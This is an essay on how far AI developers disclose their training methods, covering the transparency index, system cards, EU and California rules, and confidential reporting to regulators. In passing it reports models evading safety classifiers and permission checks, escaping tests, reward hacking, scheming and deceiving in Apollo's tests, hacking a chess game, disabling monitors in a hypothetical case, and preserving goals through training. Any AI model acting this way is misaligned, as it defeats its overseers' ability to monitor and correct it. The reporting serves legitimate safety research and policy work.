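The fullest measure of what companies publish about their training is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard whose third and latest edition appeared in December 2025. The researchers finished scoring before California's SB 53 took effect and before the EU could fine anyone under its rules for general-purpose models. The index is therefore mainly a record of what companies chose to publish when they faced little risk of legal penalties.

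### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model (data, computation, training methods), 30 the model itself and 36 its use. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreeing 89 per cent of the time, and the companies could then challenge the results.

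The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The drop since 2024 looks worse than it was because more than half of the indicators were new, some of the old ones had become stricter, and the index covered DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time. Scores fell by an average of just under 6 points across the eight companies whose changes Wan and colleagues report. Individual changes varied widely, with Mistral losing 37 points and IBM gaining 31.

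Companies scored worst on the subjects closest to training:

| Company and model | Data acquisition | Data properties | Computation | Disclosed stages and objectives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% | 44% | Yes |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 11% | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 0% | No |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 0% | No |
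| All 13 companies | 31% | 15% | 26% | About half |

The last column combines two indicators: whether the company disclosed every stage of training and whether it explained each stage's purpose. Fewer companies met them than in earlier editions. Meta, for example, met both in 2024 but neither with Llama 4. Only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train its model.

A company can get both points without revealing much. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which lists Google's answers and scores, shows that Google earned the point for stages with a three-item list: pretraining on filtered data, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. It earned the other point with a short account of how these stages make the model safer. The invented company from earlier sections, which rewards its model for predicting the results of its own actions, could earn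 both points by writing only that it used pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning made the model better at long software tasks. The index is a reasonable test of whether a company describes its training at all, but a high score doesn't mean that the company has revealed its new methods.

According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI answered the question about training stages by pointing to a statement that it had scaled up reinforcement learning by another factor of ten. The scorers decided that this contained no substantive information.

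### What recent release documents contain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. The section on how Anthropic trained the model is less than a page long and mostly about data. Anthropic describes post-training there in one sentence, saying it aimed to align the model's behaviour with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values it wants its models to have.

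That section doesn't mention reinforcement learning. A reader can work out that Anthropic used it from the alignment chapter, which has a heading about "reward hacking and lying in RL environments".

Anthropic is much more open about how the model behaves. It reports that the model is among the best it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. The training section makes no comparison with earlier models, so an alignment researcher can't tell from it whether a change in training could explain these behaviors. Anthropic has signed the Code of Practice, so the AI Office should have received such a comparison.

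The previous release was no more informative. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists "training data and methods" among the things Anthropic did not disclose about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

OpenAI describes its newest generation in similarly broad terms. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". In the overview of the model's system card, OpenAI attributes better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading determines the reward, so OpenAI has disclosed that it changed something about what it rewards. But the change could be a grader that is better at catching cheating, a new set of rubrics or something like the invented company's predictions, and an outsider would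 have different things to test in each case.

OpenAI says that, as a safeguard, it trained Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

Google's answers about Gemini 2.5 also give more detail about safety training than about training for ability. Google says it used existing models to search for prompts that made Gemini misbehave, then had models and people revise the bad responses for supervised fine-tuning. It found prompts for reinforcement learning in a similar way, by having models interact with each other. Google gives these details in an answer about synthetic data, not in the answers about stages or objectives.

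DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model R1, published far more. Its January 2025 paper describes four training stages that alternate between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It names the algorithm, GRPO, and explains that simple programs checked the model's answers in mathematics and coding. It also discusses two approaches that DeepSeek tried and abandoned, information for which the EU's documentation form has no field. DeepSeek did not publish the training data or the code.

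| Document | Stages and objectives | Source of reward or feedback | Computation | Level of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 system card, September 2026 | Pretraining, then post-training towards the values in a published constitution | Crowd workers choose between answers | No figure in the training section | Existence |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra launch post and system card overview, September 2026 | Pretraining and reinforcement learning, both changed to improve alignment | Grading, of an unspecified kind | No figure in either passage | Existence |
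| Google, Gemini 2.5 answers to the index, 2025 | Three stages, explained mainly in terms of safety | People, and "critic" feedback | Withheld; type of chip named | General description |
| DeepSeek, R1 paper, January 2025 | Four stages, each explained | Programs for checkable tasks, reward models for others | No figure for R1; hardware and training time followed in the September 2025 version | General description, with parts of a recipe |

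The lower two rows describe older models, so the table doesn't rank the companies as they are today. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026. Its cards for intermediate models were brief on some points. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for instance, describes data processing as removing duplicates and filtering out harmful or low-quality material.

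### Required and voluntary disclosures

The law required very little of this information about methods. DeepSeek published its paper before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, and Google was answering a voluntary survey. SB 53 covers some of what Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026, but not their accounts of training.

The effect of regulation is more visible in the administrative details of Anthropic's system card than in its sentence on post-training. The opening pages cover the model's languages, its output (text only), its usage policy and a way to contact the company, all of which SB 53 requires. They also name an Irish subsidiary as the model's provider in Europe and explain that a single Frontier Compliance Framework covers both SB 53 and the EU's Code. Some of this might have appeared without regulation.

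OpenAI's refusal training is harder to classify. If OpenAI promised such a safeguard in its published framework, SB 53 would require it to summarise what it had done to keep that promise. That summary could be less detailed than the account OpenAI gave.

### What the EU summaries reveal

Only the public summaries of training content, among the documents described here, exist because a law requires them. They cover data, and neither of the summaries for OpenAI's and Anthropic's main 2026 models reveals a new method. However, the one for GPT-6 Astra contains some useful clues.

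In its summary for Astra, OpenAI names the model's predecessors GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, along with specialised models that produced examples for reasoning, coding and safety. OpenAI also had experienced professionals create data based on real office work. The summary doesn't specify whether Astra was trained to imitate these examples or rewarded for solving them.

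OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date for the model's training data and 3 September as the date it went on the EU market, so some training must have taken place in the four weeks before release. This was probably post-training, since pretraining a model of this size normally takes longer.

Readers are unlikely to detect a change in training method by comparing successive summaries. AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026) found that Google's summary for that model differed only minimally from the one for Gemini 3 Pro. Google (2026) uses the Gemini 3 Pro summary for a family of models, including an image generator and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and gives a single date of entry to the EU market, November 2025. If Google added a training stage for a later model in the family, the summary would not show it unless the stage changed the data.

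It isn't settled whether one summary can cover so many models. Google names Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as part of the family, but AI Accountability Lab lists what appears to be the same model in its preliminary list of models without a summary. Either the lab overlooked that the model belongs to the family or it doesn't accept a shared summary.

Most of the best grades in the lab's table go to small developers of open models, such as Pleias and OpenLLM France. The lab gave the same marks to seven of the eight Anthropic summaries it has graded, C for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

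### Outside reviews and complaints

When the EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026, AI Accountability Lab accused most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations". In its summary for Gemma 4, for example, Google mentioned only sectors such as education, government and law where it should have named its large public datasets. The lab gave that section 7 per cent for transparency and zero for usefulness, compared with 60 and 54 per cent for the whole summary.

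These judgements come from researchers who want detailed summaries, and the AI Office could accept less detail. The lab, citing Euractiv, reports that the Office is investigating whether the summaries comply.

One early complaint in California came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its own framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that the framework required extra safeguards for such a model, to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. In its view, the framework's wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods.

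The disagreement was about how to interpret OpenAI's framework. A regulator could resolve it by examining the framework, the test results and the safeguards, and might not need to ask how OpenAI had trained the model.

### Whether the laws have made a difference

The AI Act has led companies to publish more about their training data. According to the 2025 index, OpenAI disclosed nothing about the size of its training data. It now discloses that Astra's training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text. This is still vague and would probably not earn OpenAI a point, because the index requires a figure rather than a minimum. Meta and DeepSeek, which were not on the Code's list of signatories in September, have also published summaries.

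There is little sign that developers are disclosing more or less about their training methods. OpenAI mentioned using more reinforcement learning for o3 and better grading for Astra. Anthropic got no points for disclosing Claude 4's training stages or objectives, and the training section for Fable 5.1 would probably not earn any either, since it doesn't break post-training into stages.

This contrast is some evidence that the law has had an effect. If companies had simply become more open, they would probably have published more about both subjects, not just the one that the AI Act requires them to summarise. But a reward formula is usually worth more to a rival than a list of data types, so a company might start with data even if it were becoming more open by choice.

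The index can't settle the matter yet. Wan and colleagues believe that the Code had no influence on how much companies had disclosed by the time of their scoring, so the laws can't explain the decline since 2024. They put much of the secrecy down to other pressures: copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing data, and companies may see their spending on computation as a competitive advantage. Signatories of the Code did score 11 points higher than other companies, but mainly on indicators about how people use the models. More open companies may also have been readier to sign. (Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, helped write the Code.)

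Wan and colleagues expect the EU summaries to raise scores on data in later editions. A fair test of the laws' effect on disclosure about methods would need the same companies and the same indicators before and after the laws took effect. Even then, there would be no obvious comparison group, because the largest developers sell their models in both Europe and California.

Some companies are open about training despite competition. IBM earned every available point for data, computation and methods, and disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million. It sells mainly to businesses, which may demand such information before they build on a model, and a rival would gain less from copying a small model than a frontier one.

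The laws could also make companies less willing to volunteer information. When Google declined to reveal how much computation it had used for Gemini 2.5, it argued that rivals could combine the figure with the model's size, architecture and a summary of its training data to learn about Google's proprietary approach. The AI Act now requires Google to publish such a summary, which by Google's reasoning makes other details about its training riskier to disclose.

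## Whether confidential disclosure helps independent alignment researchers

Companies publish little about their newest training methods, so independent alignment researchers may have to depend on what regulators learn in confidence. A confidential report could improve their work only if the regulator received a useful description of the method, its staff saw why the method mattered, and they found a lawful way to act on the information or share it while researchers could still use it.

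A single failed step can leave researchers with nothing. If each of the four steps succeeded 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only about 24 per cent of the time. In practice the steps affect each other, since officials who understand training also ask companies better questions.

### What regulators receive

The EU does best on the first step because signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter must give the AI Office a general description of how they trained each new model. The offices in California and New York receive reports on risks and incidents, which can omit the training method.

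Employees could fill some of the gaps. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, which 高 describes as a safe and confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. If the invented company left its prediction reward out of its Model Report, one of its engineers could tell the Office about it and even give the value of λ, the weight on accurate predictions. But few engineers will risk their careers to report a reward that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

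### Who would understand it

Before its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Commissioner Virkkunen gave these figures to the European Parliament and said that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted slightly fewer people in the evaluation unit in late July.

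Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that 71 people work in the two AI Office units responsible for compliance and for the risks of the most advanced models, and that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts there in 2027. The Office would still be well short of the 160 supervisory staff that the think tank Pour Demain recommends by 2030, a figure cited in Christoph's (2026) *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

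These numbers matter less for reading reports than for testing their claims. Only a few companies make models with systemic risk, so one expert could probably read every training-method description the Office receives in a year. An expert who had trained models with reinforcement learning might quickly spot the weakness in the invented company's reward, which a cybersecurity specialist could easily miss. Finding out whether the model exploits that weakness would take much longer, and Christoph considers the pool of qualified outside evaluators even smaller than the Office's staff.

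The EU AI Office has had difficulty hiring. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the Office's job postings listed salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies could earn millions. The Office could also hire only EU citizens, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute could recruit from almost anywhere and had about 90 technical staff that August.

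The state offices are newer to the subject. New York's DIGIT announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026. California's Office of Emergency Services employs at least one specialist in AI policy, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*. *Trust but Verify* says that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI models.

### What officials may share, and when

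Even an official who understands the method can't simply send it to a university.

| | AI Office | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the office receive the method? | A general description, from signatories of the Code | Only if a company volunteers it | Only if a company volunteers it or DIGIT adopts a new rule |
| What could it tell researchers? | General warnings that reveal no trade secrets | Anonymised annual reports on incidents | Annual reports on the safety of frontier models |

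The New York reports, which Spangler mentions, will also recommend changes to the RAISE Act. DIGIT could use the reports to argue that companies should describe their training, but it would still need a new rule or law to require this.

Finally, a warning has to reach researchers soon enough to be useful. In the 2027 example, the invented company adopts its reward in February and sends the AI Office its Model Report in October. Suppose an official notices the problem in November, gets an answer from the company in January 2028 and receives an expert's evaluation in April. If lawyers then take two months to check a public warning for trade secrets, researchers will read it in June 2028, 16 months after the company adopted the reward. The company may have replaced the model by then, though the warning could still be useful if other companies have adopted similar rewards.

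### How confidential disclosure could help

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed proposal for confidential reporting. Under it, companies would tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, including the training techniques and objectives (for example, reward functions). Officials could therefore learn about the prediction reward before the model existed, far earlier than under any current EU or state law.

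Independent experts would not receive this information. They would get reports on risks, harms and safeguards, including incidents that nearly caused harm, and would advise the government in return. Participating companies would get the same safety information, anonymised where attribution could damage a company's reputation. A researcher who read that an unnamed developer's model had started switching off monitoring software could design a test for this without knowing what the developer had rewarded in training.

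Officials who knew the method could also help her by commissioning an evaluation aimed at the reward's likely weakness, such as a set of difficult tasks in which the model can always choose an easy, predictable action. If the test revealed no secrets, they could publish it for others to use. Christoph notes that the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea already belong to a network developing shared approaches to evaluation. Officials could share a test through such a network more easily than a description of the company's training.

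Public research funding may be the most promising option. The Commission could invite researchers to study what happens when a model's reward depends on predicting the effects of its own actions. A university team could then train a small open model this way and publish everything, because the experiment would be its own. If only one company used such a reward, the call for proposals would need careful wording, since a rival might infer the company's method from it.

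Officials can also consult the Scientific Panel on which problems to study. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models escaped from tests. At its meeting on 23 November 2026, members discussed how to begin work on subjects including evaluations and loss of control, and the Office invited them to suggest more. A member who had seen a worrying training method while working for the Office could raise the general problem at a panel meeting without describing the method to outsiders.

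A regulator could also compare companies' public claims with their confidential reports. If the invented company told customers that its model's written reasoning was a reliable guide to the model's behaviour, but warned in its Model Report that the reasoning was becoming unreadable, the AI Office could demand an explanation. Researchers would benefit if the company withdrew the claim, because many of them use such reasoning to monitor models.

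Finally, a confidential file can preserve evidence. In the EU, signatories keep their technical files for ten years after release, so a court or parliamentary inquiry might learn in 2035 what behavior a company rewarded when training a 2027 model. This would help historians of AI safety more than anyone trying to make the 2027 model safer, unless later models still used the same training method.

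Kolt and colleagues also expect reporting to make companies more careful. An engineer who has to explain a reward to an outside expert may notice its weakness while writing the explanation. That would make the model safer even if independent researchers never learned about the reward.

These are mostly reasons to expect confidential disclosure to help, rather than evidence that it has. The closest real example is the panel's questions in autumn 2026, which concerned escapes and companies' safety practices. Neither the AI Office nor the state offices have yet shown that they can use confidential descriptions of training methods to improve outside research.

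### Why it may not be enough

To find out what a training method does, a researcher usually needs a model trained with it or enough detail to train one herself. An official's warning can help her decide where to look, but she can't check the official's evidence. An expert who has seen the evidence in confidence can't publish it, so other scientists can't find the expert's mistakes.

Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and other academics have argued that companies should disclose more to the public, not only to governments. They point out that journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify a technology's harms. Their examples of what companies should publish are safety practices and test results, so their argument supports publishing training methods only by extension.

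*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that governments which want evidence before regulating should first adopt rules that help people find, study and debate the risks. A report that only a few officials can read may help them find a risk, but it does little to support debate. *Trust but Verify* takes a more hopeful view, treating SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better policy later. Both views could be right, because confidential evidence might persuade lawmakers to require more public evidence.

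Kolt and colleagues propose sharing information about safeguards with outside experts while keeping information about development methods within government, but they acknowledge that alignment techniques can be both. The prediction reward, for example, could count as a safeguard against side effects or as a way of improving the model's programming. Much of what alignment researchers most want to know fits both categories, and a cautious company would classify all of it as development.

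The proposal also says that meaningfully understanding models trained on human feedback requires detailed information about that feedback and the reward model. This suggests that the "high-level description" in the EU's Model Report would often be too vague even for the officials who receive it.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds similar weaknesses in rules about training data. The disclosures those rules require often don't match the rules' goals, and may not change what developers do or what the public understands. The mismatch would be even larger for training methods if the goal were to help outside researchers, because the EU designed its confidential reports for supervision.

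Confidential access can even hinder a researcher. For example, an expert might read about the prediction reward while evaluating the model for the AI Office, and six months later her students might independently propose an experiment with a similar reward. If she publishes it, the company may accuse her of using its secret, and she would find it hard to prove otherwise. A careful expert might therefore avoid the subject, and the field would lose the person best prepared to study it.

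Still, many alignment studies can be done without knowing the training method. The most effective tools in *AuditBench*, for example, seem to have relied on access to the model. So it helps to look at a case where one company kept a new method largely secret and another published a similar one.

### What outsiders learned from o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason, but it didn't publish the reward, the algorithm or the data. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full version.

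Four months later, DeepSeek released R1's weights, a paper on how R1 was trained, and six smaller models trained on its outputs. Anyone could read R1's full reasoning.

Researchers could do useful work on o1 with access only to the model. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research, a safety lab, put o1 and other models in situations where deception would help them reach a goal. Once o1 had deceived someone, it kept up the deception in its answers to more than 85 per cent of follow-up questions. The research group Palisade asked models to beat a strong chess program and found that o1-preview tried to hack the game in 37 per cent of trials, compared with 11 per cent for R1. These tests showed that o1 could misbehave, but outsiders couldn't trace the behaviour to a stage of its training.

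R1 made other kinds of research possible. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and other reasoning models more faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When the cue changed a model's answer, R1 described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek's ordinary model. Because DeepSeek had explained that both models came from the same pretrained model, the comparison pointed to differences in post-training.

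A summary of o1's reasoning would have been a poor substitute for the full text, since it might omit a cue that the full text mentioned. In a separate test with different hints, Anthropic's researchers found that R1 acknowledged using them only 39 per cent of the time, so the 59 per cent figure isn't a general measure of R1's honesty.

Venhoff and colleagues (2025) needed access to model weights for *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. They gave smaller R1 models 500 tasks in ten categories, recorded the models' internal activity as they reasoned, and identified patterns linked to behaviours such as expressing uncertainty or abandoning a line of thought. By strengthening or weakening a pattern, they could make the model do more or less of the linked behaviour. Nobody outside OpenAI could run this experiment on o1, because it requires changing the model's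 internal activity.

The best example of research that used the published method is *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* by Liu and colleagues (2025). They examined the formula for GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, and found that it gave models a reason to write longer wrong answers. GRPO spreads the score for each answer over the answer's tokens:

score per token = A / L

Here A is how far the answer's reward is above or below the average, and L is the answer's length in tokens. In the film question from the introduction, a wrong answer gets A = −0.375. Each token gets −0.00375 if the answer is 100 tokens long, but only −0.000375 if it is 1,000 tokens long. The model therefore gets a smaller penalty per token for a long wrong answer than for a short one. Liu and colleagues proposed a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by length.

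"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" found that DeepSeek's pretrained model sometimes stopped to reconsider its answers before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had presented this behavior as something that emerged during reinforcement learning. Outsiders could check the claim because DeepSeek had released the pretrained model.

| What an outsider wants to find out | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
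|---|---|---|
| Does the model cheat or deceive in tests? | Yes, through ordinary access | Yes |
| Does its full reasoning mention what influenced its answer? | No, only a summary is available | Yes |
| Which internal patterns affect its reasoning? | No | Yes |
| Does the training algorithm have a flaw? | No | Yes |
| What would the model be like without one stage of its training? | No | Partly, using the earlier model or a smaller imitation |

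In a more recent example, Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasons unprompted about how its actions during training will shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same kind of reasoning could preserve bad goals. Apollo could identify this behavior because it could read the model's reasoning. To find out why the model does this, researchers would probably need to know what Z.ai rewarded during training, or run similar training themselves.

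### What the comparison can't prove

DeepSeek published its method, the weights and the model's reasoning at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Chua and Evans mainly needed the reasoning, and Venhoff and colleagues mainly needed the weights. Only the work on GRPO depended directly on the algorithm, which DeepSeek had already published in 2024 in a paper about an earlier model for mathematics. The comparison is therefore better evidence for giving researchers access to models than for making companies describe their training.

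It also compares publication with secrecy, neither of which is confidential disclosure to a regulator. The EU's duties for general-purpose models didn't yet apply when the two models came out. The American and British AI safety institutes got access to o1 before its full release, tested it, and published a joint report in December 2024, so private access did lead to public information. But the report covered what o1 could do in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and did not explain how OpenAI had trained it.

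R1 was also cheap and popular, so researchers might have studied it heavily even without the paper. Its release helped DeepSeek's rivals as well as alignment researchers, and anyone with a model's weights can train away its safeguards. A full comparison would have to weigh those drawbacks against the value of the studies.

The value of confidential disclosure also depends on how long a method stays secret. DeepSeek took only four months to publish a method that produced abilities similar to OpenAI's, although nobody outside OpenAI can say how similar the two methods are. If rivals usually catch up that quickly, a regulator that takes 16 months to issue a warning may tell researchers little that they don't already know. If a method stayed secret for several years, the regulator would have more time to be useful, and researchers would also depend more on the regulator.

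### Vetted access under the Digital Services Act

The EU already has a law that lets independent researchers study companies' confidential information and publish what they find. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply for non-public data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They have been able to apply since 29 October 2025.

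A researcher applies through a national regulator. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can keep the data secure. She must also explain why she needs the data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures companies take against them. If the regulator approves, the platform has to provide access, perhaps in a secure environment where she can analyse the data but not copy it.

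A platform can object that access would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way of providing the data. The researcher must commit to publishing her results free of charge. Article 78 of the AI Act differs mainly in that it protects confidential information without giving outside scientists a route to study it.

The vetted route is only 13 months old, so it is too early to judge it by its published results. A researcher has to apply, possibly go through a dispute over trade secrets, do the study and publish it. The clearest enforcement so far concerns a separate part of Article 40, on access to data that is already public. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too difficult. That December, it fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers. The Commission is evidently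 willing to defend researchers' access. But since platforms resisted sharing data that anyone could see on their websites, AI companies would probably resist harder over a secret training reward.

Lawmakers would have to extend this system to AI developers and solve a problem that platform data seldom raises. A researcher studying a video platform can publish the percentage of teenagers who saw a harmful video without revealing any one person's data. Averaging can't conceal a training method in the same way, so a researcher who publishes that "rewarding a model for accurate predictions makes it avoid difficult tasks" reveals the company's main idea.

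One solution would be for the company to run experiments that researchers propose and send them the results. Suppose a vetted researcher suspects that the prediction reward encourages the model to list files over and over. The company could train two small models on its own computers, one with λ at 0.5 and the other with λ at 1, and an independent official could check that it did this correctly. If the second model listed files far more often, the researcher could publish that a component of the reward had caused useless actions, along with the size of the effect. She could reveal the component itself after an agreed delay.

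The company would have to provide computing power and staff time, and small models may behave differently from large ones. Readers would also have to trust the official to some extent, because they couldn't repeat the experiment until the delay ended. But the researcher could test a possible cause, which neither a risk summary nor ordinary access to the finished model would let her do.

### Publishing evidence as medicines regulators do

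The European Medicines Agency publishes the clinical trial reports that companies submit when they seek approval for a new medicine. Under a policy from 2014, companies can propose removing commercially confidential passages, but the agency decides what stays secret. It publishes the reports after the decision on the medicine, and readers must agree not to use them to seek approval for their own products.

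The agency suspended publication under the policy for most medicines in 2018, while it prepared to leave London because of Brexit, and restarted it in 2023, with an exception during the suspension for Covid-19 medicines. So even a regulator with an established policy and far more staff than the AI Office can struggle to publish large numbers of technical documents.

In January 2020 the EU's highest court rejected appeals by two drug companies, PTC Therapeutics and MSD, that wanted to keep their clinical study reports confidential. The court held that there is no general presumption that such reports are confidential, and that a company has to explain specifically how releasing a passage would harm it. Both cases arose from Regulation 1049/2001, which researchers could also use to request a Model Report from the Commission.

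Full trial reports can change what outsiders conclude. Jefferson and colleagues (2014) reviewed influenza drugs for Cochrane, a research network, using 107 clinical study reports from the European Medicines Agency and two manufacturers. They found that Tamiflu, which governments had stockpiled for pandemics, shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, but they found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. Reviewers working only from published articles would have lacked much of this evidence.

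For AI, the closest equivalent would be publishing companies' complete safety evaluations, with a regulator deciding what to redact. Researchers could then see every test the invented company ran, including those where its model switched off the monitor. They still might not learn about the prediction reward, because it is part of how the model was trained. Clinical trial reports similarly describe a drug's effects on patients rather than how it is made, and the agency normally treats manufacturing details as confidential.

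Lawmakers who wanted to make training methods public would have to explain why a training reward is different from a drug's manufacturing process, but they would have a reasonable argument. Scientists can identify a simple drug by its chemical structure, and two factories that make the same molecule to the same standard produce the same medicine. Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights in a comparable way, so its training may be one of the best available clues to how it will behave in untested situations.

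Companies could answer that drugmakers get legal protection in return. Besides patents, an EU law stops makers of generic drugs from relying on the original company's trial data for several years. Similar protection for a published reward would be hard to enforce, because a rival could use the reward inside its own laboratory for years without anyone outside finding out. A generic drug, by contrast, has to go on sale before it earns any money, and then anyone can analyse it.
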